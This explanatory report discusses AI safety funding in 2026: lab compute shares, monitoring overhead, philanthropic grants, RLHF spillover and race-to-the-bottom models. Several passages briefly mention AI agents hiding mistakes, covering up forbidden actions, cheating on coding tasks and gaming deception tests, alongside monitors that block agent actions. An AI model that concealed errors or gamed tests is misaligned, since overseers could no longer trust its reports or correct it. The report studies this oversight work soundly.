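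With growth this fast, safety research can get more resources even as its share falls. If a company's research compute quadruples in a year while the share for safety falls from 6% to 3%, its safety researchers still get twice as much compute. Whether that is good news depends on how much harder it becomes to make AI safe as the models improve.

Outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's number. The company calls its measurements a prototype and says that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. It plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data similar to what its own risk assessors have.

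Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a breakdown every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability research. Larger projects would be more likely to appear in the sample, so a company couldn't easily hide a big one under a harmless label. They want companies to report through a channel where false statements are punished, such as financial disclosures. But they think their basic method would not stop a company with a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, which would be enough to detect a large cut in capability research. If that means 6% of all compute, though, the error is bigger than their invented company's whole safety budget.

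### OpenAI's 20% measures something else

OpenAI's best-known recent figure sounds more than three times as large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that in August the company introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

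This is a surcharge on certain jobs, so its share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how many jobs the system covers. If f is the monitored work as a share of all compute before monitoring, then monitoring takes up

0.2f / (1 + 0.2f)

of the new total.

| Share of work monitored (f) | Monitoring as a share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

The two companies also measured different activities. OpenAI's number covers checking what its models do, while Anthropic's covers research and leaves out the compute for safety classifiers. A company could have a high figure on one measure and a low one on the other. The 20% is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

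Anthropic also monitors its own agents. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to IT之家. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so most serious go to a person. Most of this monitoring is a routine cost of running agents rather than research spending.

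Some of OpenAI's largest safety costs that summer may not appear in either kind of figure. Constantin reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, while its staff strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was the Hugging Face break-in. The other was that, after test results on August 7, OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

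A delay like this sets a company back and may lose it customers, but it doesn't add to the company's safety budget. It would also distort a measurement like Anthropic's. If OpenAI had counted its research compute during those two weeks, the safety share would have looked unusually high.

### Who pays outside the companies

Philanthropists fund most of the safety research at independent nonprofits. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, collects public information about 13 funders. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a website where anyone can see projects' funding requests.

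| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
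| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Giving would more than triple in a year if these expectations came true. But they are partly guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so not all of it will go to AI.

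Only about half of that billion is easy to trace. Coefficient's public database listed $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts. It did not include $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million. The database is also incomplete for 2025. It shows $324 million in Coefficient's main AI fund, but Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field.

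Even the higher total is small compared with what the companies spend. Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or almost $109 million a day. The 13 funders' expected giving for all of 2026 would pay for about 17 days of that. Their giving is also less than 2% of the $100 billion that Jones considered easy to justify, although Jones's figure would include the companies' own safety research.

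Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It provided 72% of the total in 2025 and would provide 54% in 2026. Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and has contributed to Lightcone Commons, so the field depends on one couple even more than the table shows.

A funder that provides more than half the money has a lot of influence over which research gets done and which organisations survive. Researchers whom Coefficient turns down can try the other 12 funders, which together might give about $850 million in 2026, up from $157 million in 2025. But several of them don't accept unsolicited applications.

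### The grant to Resolution

The largest of the new grants went to Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

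Resolution aims to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the frontier companies. It is looking for methods that give more confidence that a system is aligned than today's tests can, or for evidence of why that confidence is hard to get. Such evidence would also be useful, because a clear demonstration that a common approach can't work would give the companies a reason to stop relying on it.

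Resolution's method combines theory with experiments and uses AI for part of the reasoning. Resolution argues that frontier models have only recently become good enough to make real progress on theory. It also thinks theoretical work offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that push up a score. For example, a researcher can check each step of a proof, whereas a model may get a better score on a deception test by learning to recognise the test. But someone still has to make sure that the theorem is about the right thing, because a correct proof about a simplified model of AI may not apply to a real system.

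The money will pay for researchers, AI-generated reasoning and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. Salaries are well above what nonprofits and universities normally pay, though Resolution says it can't match the shares that frontier companies offer their staff. The unconditional part of the grant is about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in one day. It should fund more research than this comparison suggests, because Resolution can study models that other companies have already paid to train.

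Resolution is moving quickly because it believes superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. The grant would look reasonable on longer timelines too, since the theoretical results it funds might apply to systems quite unlike today's. But the case for paying high salaries to assemble a large team this quickly is weaker if superintelligence is thirty years away.

### Governments and payments in compute

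Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, the government's best-known fund for alignment research, worth more than £27 million. Some of its money comes from philanthropic funders and from companies whose systems the research is supposed to make safer, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Manifund found no published figure for what each of these backers gave.

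In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to work on AI interpretability, control and reliability. Its latest call offered about $1.5 million per award for one year, which would cover a small university team but few large experiments. Resolution's unconditional grant alone would fund about 72 such awards.

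Some companies give outside researchers compute instead of cash. In October, the chip maker Nvidia promised Britain compute for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued it at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. If that figure is based on market prices, the gift costs Nvidia less, because it makes the chips itself.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project for safety research on open-weight models, in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models (training them further on new data). One suggested experiment is to fine-tune a model on defensive cyber skills and measure how much this helps attackers as well as defenders. Another question is whether a model's built-in safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

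Credits like these suit researchers who already have salaries and need computing power. They can't be used to hire anyone, and they only cover work that can be done on the company's service. They also introduce researchers to a product the company sells, so the grants are partly marketing, though that doesn't make the research worse.

The leading companies have shown little interest in a large joint fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, a tenth of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. The fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025. As of November 2026, it had announced no new recipients that year, and it seems to be winding down.

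### Money that depends on AI share prices

Far more philanthropic money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more than all 13 funders together expect to give in 2026.

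The projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI will go public, so that their founders, staff and early investors can turn their holdings into cash. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had filed the necessary papers with the American regulator by late October, but Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list that year.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give when the company does well. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers model safety, biological and cyber threats, and the effects of AI on young people. By November 1 it had not published a list of recipients. Manifund's $250 million for 2026 is an estimate based on these plans, and only part of it would pay for safety research as the term is normally used.

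Safety funding that comes from AI shares has two weaknesses. It falls when the companies do badly, whatever the state of the research. If a foundation holds only AI shares and gives away 5% of its wealth each year, a 50% fall in their price halves its grants. Funders might also hesitate to pay for work that could hurt the companies they hold shares in, such as an investigation that leads a government to block a model. Stan says independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

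Redwood Research is a good test of this worry. It was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Coefficient pays for much of Redwood's work. Redwood is more credible as an investigator if its income doesn't depend on OpenAI's share price.

The link has some benefit, because AI shares will probably be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is when safety research is most urgent. Some philanthropists invest this way on purpose and call it mission hedging. Someone who holds AI shares has more to give if superintelligence seems two years away, and less if progress stalls and there is more time. But the hedge fails if governments slow AI development, because share prices would probably drop just when researchers had time to use the money.

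Donors can avoid most of this by selling their shares soon after a listing and investing in something else. Coefficient, which also invests in AI and biosecurity companies that work on its causes, has a rule for a similar problem. It announced in October that by default it would donate its shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its funding of AI policy would not depend on companies that the policy might affect. The Astralis Foundation goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Neither rule affects the size of the field's future income if most new donors got rich from AI.

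### Could the field use more money?

Resolution says the challenge for nonprofits is turning extra capital into safety progress, and the terms of its own grant suggest this isn't easy. A third of the money depends on hiring and compute needs because neither Coefficient nor Resolution can be sure how fast a new organisation will find good people.

Many people apply for AI safety funding. When grantmaking.ai, a new programme run under Manifund, gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the programme had enough money to fund only 33, at about $30,000 each. A small fund for research on corrigibility, which means getting AI systems to accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main round but recommended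 $63 million.

These numbers show that small funders could give more without running out of projects that their reviewers like. They don't show how good the projects are, because reviewers usually judge a proposal long before anybody knows whether it will work. They also may not apply to an organisation that wants to spend $100 million, which has to find many experienced researchers at once.

Safety researchers are still scarce. If a funder doubles its budget but has to pay 50% more per researcher, it can hire only a third more people, and many of them will come from other safety teams. Newcomers add to the total, but they need mentoring, often from the same experienced researchers. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, had made 1,276 grants by November, nearly all in 2026, averaging about $7,000. It now offers up to $200,000 to people switching careers. This funding should help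 on timelines of five or ten years, but someone who starts this winter probably won't be leading a research team by the end of 2027.

In September, Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new organisations, offering from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a group ready to expand. It probably wouldn't need to advertise for founders if good organisations were already waiting for that much money.

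Compute is easier to buy. Resolution's conditional $52 million would pay for more than two million hours of work by AI agents at $22 an hour, the rate Anthropic reported for its automated alignment experiment. But people would still have to choose the questions and decide which results to believe, and a small team would have a great deal of output to check.

Funding doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models unless the companies agree. Researchers can download open-weight models and change them however they like, but they need a company's permission to study its newest system from the inside. OpenAI gave outsiders some access after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has promised more to embedded evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to create an incentive with a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier companies to inspect each other's security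 before they release models. The prize money is unlikely to be the main attraction for a company that spends $109 million a day on compute and infrastructure.

Funders also need staff to assess proposals. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 people working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people in its AI resilience team, or one for every $83 million. A team that small can make a few very large grants, but it can't look closely at hundreds of proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was delayed, and the head of the organisation that runs it admitted that some applications its evaluators recommended never went forward. Schmidt Sciences, another funder, planned to choose the winners of two calls for proposals by the summer but had not announced any by November.

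The field could probably make good use of a few times its 2025 funding, particularly for compute, small projects and training, but it could not quickly do the same with $100 billion. Teachers, organisations and grantmakers take time to develop, so a large sum promised today may not produce much extra research for several years.

The main figures measure different things over different periods, so they cannot be added together.

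| Who pays | Amount | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% | July 13–20, 2026 | Share of research and development compute, without work that also improves capabilities or safety classifiers |
| Anthropic | About 12% | July 13–20, 2026 | Same share, counting only research that AI systems did |
| OpenAI | About 20% extra | August 2026 | Monitoring, relative to the compute cost of the work it covers |
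| 13 philanthropic funders | $566 million | 2025 | One year of giving, with some double counting |
| 13 philanthropic funders | $1.85 billion | Expected for 2026 | One year of giving, including some work on other risks |
| Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | July 2026 | A single grant |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | June 2026 | Planned grants for AI resilience, much broader than safety research |
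| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | As of November 2026 | Whole fund, from government, companies and philanthropists |
| AI Forge | About $1.5 million | November 2026 call | One award for one year |
| Nvidia | $250 million in compute | October 2026 | Five years of support for British research, at Nvidia's valuation |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits | August 2026 | One project |

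## Does safety research also make AI more capable and more profitable?

Anthropic's 6% figure excludes safety work that also improves its models' capabilities, so the company evidently does some research that serves both purposes. Capability gains that come as a side effect of safety research, known as spillover, complicate the case for larger safety budgets, because the same money might both make superintelligence safer and bring it closer. But these gains could also earn back part of the research's cost.

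The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It began as alignment research, and a few years later it helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Christiano and several colleagues published a prototype in 2017. They wanted AI systems to learn goals that nobody can easily write down as a formula, such as doing a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. From these choices, a second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r such that

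P(the person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two clips have the same score, the person is equally likely to pick either. If one clip scores one point higher, the person picks it 73% of the time. The robot then practised getting high scores from the reward model, which could judge far more attempts than a person had time to watch.

Christiano did not think RLHF would solve alignment. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. One of the harder ideas was debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge.

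OpenAI later used the method on language models. A model that has only learned to predict internet text may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often list several in a row. Training on people's ratings makes it much more likely to answer. text-davinci-002 learned by imitating outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 learned from a reward model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few days after text-davinci-003.

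Two months later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020. By then ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS cited in a reader's comment on the essay. Christiano had written that human feedback was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

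One critic doubted this and argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also become much more capable, and that training it on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter gave most of the credit to the chat window, which was free and easy to use.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, that threatened and insulted some users. The critic, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without a reward model, called the result "economically unviable". If the guess was right, human feedback was worth more to a business than ordinary test scores suggested. Those scores measure a model's average performance, but a company also needs to know how its chatbot will behave when thousands of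 people try to make it misbehave.

### How much sooner did it make AI arrive?

In the same discussion, Christiano and the critic tried to estimate the damage. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. This was an increase of 2–5%, since the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted that such an increase was plausible and guessed that it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks.

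The critic thought this money would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so multiplied its effect by three to five. This raised the estimate from 1–2 weeks to 3–10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and chose a final estimate of 8–16 weeks.

They disagreed more about how much of this to blame on human feedback. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it, or at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought that other methods could have produced nearly the same chatbot, so he would attribute much less than his one to four weeks to human feedback. The critic also worried that, with Google and Microsoft racing, more companies were building powerful AI and regulation would probably be harder to pass, which an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

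Christiano expected little spillover on general grounds, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because AI progress doesn't double when twice as many people work on it at once. If safety researchers make up 2% of researchers and each adds a fifth as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does, they would account for about 0.4% of progress, or two weeks in ten years.

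That is an average, and research results are very uneven. Most safety projects probably add nothing to capabilities, while one like human feedback may add more than all the others together. Safety researchers also can't assume that their ideas have already occurred to the companies. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) criticises this assumption among safety-minded people who discuss capabilities in public. When a complicated question has many plausible approaches, an outsider may well try one that the experts haven't.

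Another objection was that Christiano's work either made no difference, because somebody else would have developed human feedback anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most research makes a difference by getting something done sooner or differently. If the work did speed up AI, people still have to weigh that harm against the benefits.

By one measure, a safety project helps overall if it shortens the remaining safety work by more than it shortens the wait for superintelligence. By Christiano's estimate of ChatGPT's effect, human feedback had to save safety researchers at most four weeks to be worthwhile, even if it was entirely responsible for the release. By the critic's estimate, it might have had to save them 16 weeks. If another team would have developed the method a little later, both the speedup and the safety benefit are smaller.

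Work on human feedback probably saved researchers more than four weeks, given how much later work builds on it, though some of that benefit came late. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times as large. The criticism he therefore found most compelling was that safety researchers could have worked on other things while somebody else developed human feedback. The commercial benefit, by contrast, came as soon as ChatGPT was released.

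Christiano stands by the work, but he wrote in the essay's opening that research on human feedback isn't automatically good and that alignment research should address real alignment problems.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Spillover is hard to measure partly because many safety tests also measure capability. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues studied this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They tested dozens of models and gave each model a single capability score, which summarised its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then ranked the models on various safety tests and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking.

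A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1st to 5th on capability, and the same models rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a safety test. Only the top two have swapped places, so the rank correlation is 0.9.

Ren and colleagues found correlations of around 0.8 between models' general capabilities and their scores on two well-known tests, TruthfulQA and ETHICS. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements. A company could therefore do better on both just by training a more capable model, and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

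The pattern did not hold for every test. The correlation was weak for one measure of calibration, which is high when the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It was strong for the Brier score, another measure of calibration that also improves when a model gets more answers right. On tests of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

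These correlations mostly show that capability research raises safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. They also make it hard to tell what a safety budget has achieved. One remedy is to compare a model with others of similar capability. If those average 65% on an honesty test and a new model gets 75%, the extra ten points need an explanation other than capability, and safety research is a good candidate.

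Some newer experiments measure safety and capability separately. When Anthropic's AI agents looked for ways to reduce deception and other failures in August 2026, the researchers also checked whether the model had become much less capable. The same check would also show if the safety work had made the model more capable.

### Who pays for research that a company can use?

People draw opposite conclusions from the overlap. Optimists conclude that companies will pay for safety research out of self-interest, without needing a law or a donor. Anthropic's October statement that its safety research has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit supports this view. The company said the same of its biomedical research and its discounts for nonprofits.

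This is attractive for donors as well. If a $10 million safety project produces results worth $7 million to the company, a donor only has to add $3 million to make it worthwhile for the company. If the results are worth $12 million, the company should do the research anyway, and a donation would mostly replace the company's own spending. If the results have no commercial value, someone else has to pay the full $10 million.

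The same numbers also support the pessimistic conclusion that safety budgets partly fund the danger they are meant to reduce, while work that nobody can sell gets no funding. A company that chooses research by its commercial value will start with the $12 million project, whether or not it reduces the risk the most. This kind of project is also the most likely to speed up AI, because a model that does what customers want brings in more money, which buys more chips. And if a method makes models more obedient, a careless developer can use it too.

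Anthropic's new charitable fund could in principle pay for unprofitable safety research. The company plans to give the fund 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve, and the board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. But Anthropic's main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers who lose out because of AI. It also mentions large donations to nonprofits, but doesn't say whether those would include safety researchers.

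A recent change at Anthropic shows that longer-term work can lose priority even when nobody is thinking about sales. The company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts people can make sense of. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

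Lindsey gives safety reasons for the shift. Like Pachocki, Lindsey worries that developers can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning. Researchers also need to find out why models have tried to cover up forbidden actions. The shift is sensible if superintelligence is two years away. But a company has plenty of commercial reasons to find out why its agents misbehave, and far fewer to fund a complete theory of how they work. If superintelligence takes thirty years, that theory may be what outside funders most need to support.

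Overlap therefore increases the amount of safety research but skews it toward commercially useful projects. Companies will probably fund monitoring and reliable agents reasonably well, because customers need them too. Philanthropists and governments can do more good by funding research that has no customers, such as the theoretical work at Resolution.

### What counts as capability research?

Anyone measuring how much a company spends on safety has to decide how to count research that serves both safety and capabilities. In November 2026, two pairs of researchers published proposals on this. Both pairs were concerned with pacing AI development, so they mainly wanted to define capability research, and safety research is part of what falls outside their definitions.

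*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Cutting the compute that goes to the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. This should remain true even if companies change or relabel their work in response. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it.

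The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because they think outside access to models spreads power and information about what AI can do. So they leave some work out of the capabilities total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found these categories too hard to judge, one or both could go back into the total. A company's official safety share could then fall to zero even if its research hadn't changed.

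In doubtful cases, they would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They are also less concerned about how a project is classified if it uses very little compute. They stress that the definition can't be used to predict for certain whether a particular project will make AI more capable.

Dean and Larsen use a similarly broad definition, under which any positive effect on capabilities is enough. Under their scheme, a company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on which kind of chip, and with what code and data. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work in an hour. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into categories. The company publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them.

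Their definition also covers compute used outside the research department. Their invented company uses 2% of its compute to serve customers whose conversations it later uses for training, and counting this brings the total for capabilities to 66%. Idle chips include spares and new machines that nobody has switched on yet.

The blog version by Dean and Larsen adds a second example, in which the company has moved most of this compute to other uses:

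| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

If all the other research is about safety, the safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%, more than the one-third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues demanded. Most of this rise comes from cutting capability research from 64% of all compute to 19%. If the company had instead raised safety research to 11 units for every 64 of capability research, the share would have been only 15%.

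### Three borderline projects

Dean and Larsen say that the exact definition isn't very important, as long as research outside the capabilities category can't have large effects on capabilities. That may be true for someone who wants to slow AI down, but the safety share depends heavily on the definition. Take the invented company before the change, with 4 units of undisputed safety research and 64 units of capability research, and suppose that the 64 include these projects:

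| Project | Compute | Effect on safety | Effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of difficult coding tasks that shows whether agents cheat | 1 unit | Researchers can catch cheating | The company also trains its agents on the tasks |
| A study of why an agent hid a mistake | 3 units | The next version hides fewer mistakes | It also finishes more of its work |
| Human feedback training for a new chatbot | 8 units | It refuses dangerous requests more often | It follows instructions better |

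The company's safety share depends on how the same work is classified. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the coding tasks, the study and the chatbot training are all capability research, and the share is 4/68, or 6%. If work is classified by its main purpose, the coding tasks and the study probably count as safety research and the chatbot training still counts as capability research, which gives 8/68, or 12%. If any benefit to safety is enough, all three count as safety research, and the share is 16/68, or 24%.

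*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes alignment research from work that makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by giving it better training data. The research can involve running experiments or improving people's understanding of what they are aiming for. The chatbot training is mostly work on a particular system, because the company is applying a known method to a product. The study of the hidden mistake starts as research and becomes work on a particular system when engineers use the results to retrain the agent.

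A strict rule suits a limit on capability research, because a generous one would allow a lot of progress. But under a strict limit, the study of the hidden mistake would use up part of the company's allowance for capabilities, and it would have to compete with projects that improve the product more. Companies would then have less self-interest in funding overlapping research than they do today, and might do less of it. If the measure only informs the public, a company could avoid this problem by publishing the strict figure and listing the borderline projects separately.

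No rule based on compute would have detected the spillover from human feedback early on. The 2017 experiments needed few chips by modern lab standards, and even the critic in the 2023 discussion doubted that turning the underlying model into ChatGPT had taken much computing power. Westover and Sheffield can safely ignore small projects when adding up a company's compute, but the whole industry may later use an idea from one of them.

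## What does commercial competition do to safety work?

Some safety research earns back its cost, as human feedback did when it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. The rest takes researchers, chips and time that a company could use to build a better model, as its competitors may be doing. Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good practices through a race to the top, but he calls the danger of a commercial race to the bottom "very real". Researchers have built mathematical models of the race to the bottom, and the promises AI companies have made since 2023 provide a few cases for testing those models.

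### Why each team cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

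In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, nothing if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e would depend largely on how much business it loses to the winner.

Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. The cut therefore gains it εse/μ. But it also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain is no larger than the cost, at

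s = μ / (en)

or they choose complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formula gives s = 0.4, and so a 60% risk of disaster. No team wants this result. If all five chose complete safety, each would still win one time in five and nobody would cause a disaster, but any one of them could then do better by cutting a little.

Extra teams increase the risk because each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be, while the advantage it gets from a small cut in safety precautions stays the same.

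Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that better information also increases the risk. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

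A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. The second team could still win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. But letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to undercut. With a smaller lead, the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead.

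There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information if capability matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams reduce the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

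In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier companies today know much more. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This most resembles a race with public information and a small lead, for which the model predicts hardly any safety. AI companies do take precautions, some of them expensive, so the model must be missing something.

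### One budget for speed and safety

In a newer model, from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does. If more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

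When enough companies compete, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching AGI first is worth 10 to a company, and that AGI carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 200, no matter who causes it. The winner expects 10 − 20 = −10, and a company that stays out while someone else wins expects −20. Each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. Dziuda explains this reasoning in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The same reasoning could explain why some company heads warn of extinction and still spend billions on the technology.

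Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the money on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Limiting access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few strong competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in having fewer companies, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. Neither model includes what people would lose with less competition. OpenAI wrote in its November 30 essay that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a serious objection to having fewer companies if the product is superintelligence.

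Two of the model's other results are relevant to what companies did in 2026. In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too. Companies may also want rules for the whole industry, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. David Sacks suspected that the call for pacing was an attempt to protect the leading companies. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is also based on self-interest, but in the model the rules would make everyone safer.

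### What the models leave out

In these models, safety only slows developers down or costs them money. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, pointed out that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, for example, so work on reliability can help a company win. This applies much less to rare catastrophes, because a customer can notice within a week that an agent is unreliable, but not that it has a one in a thousand chance of doing something terrible next year.

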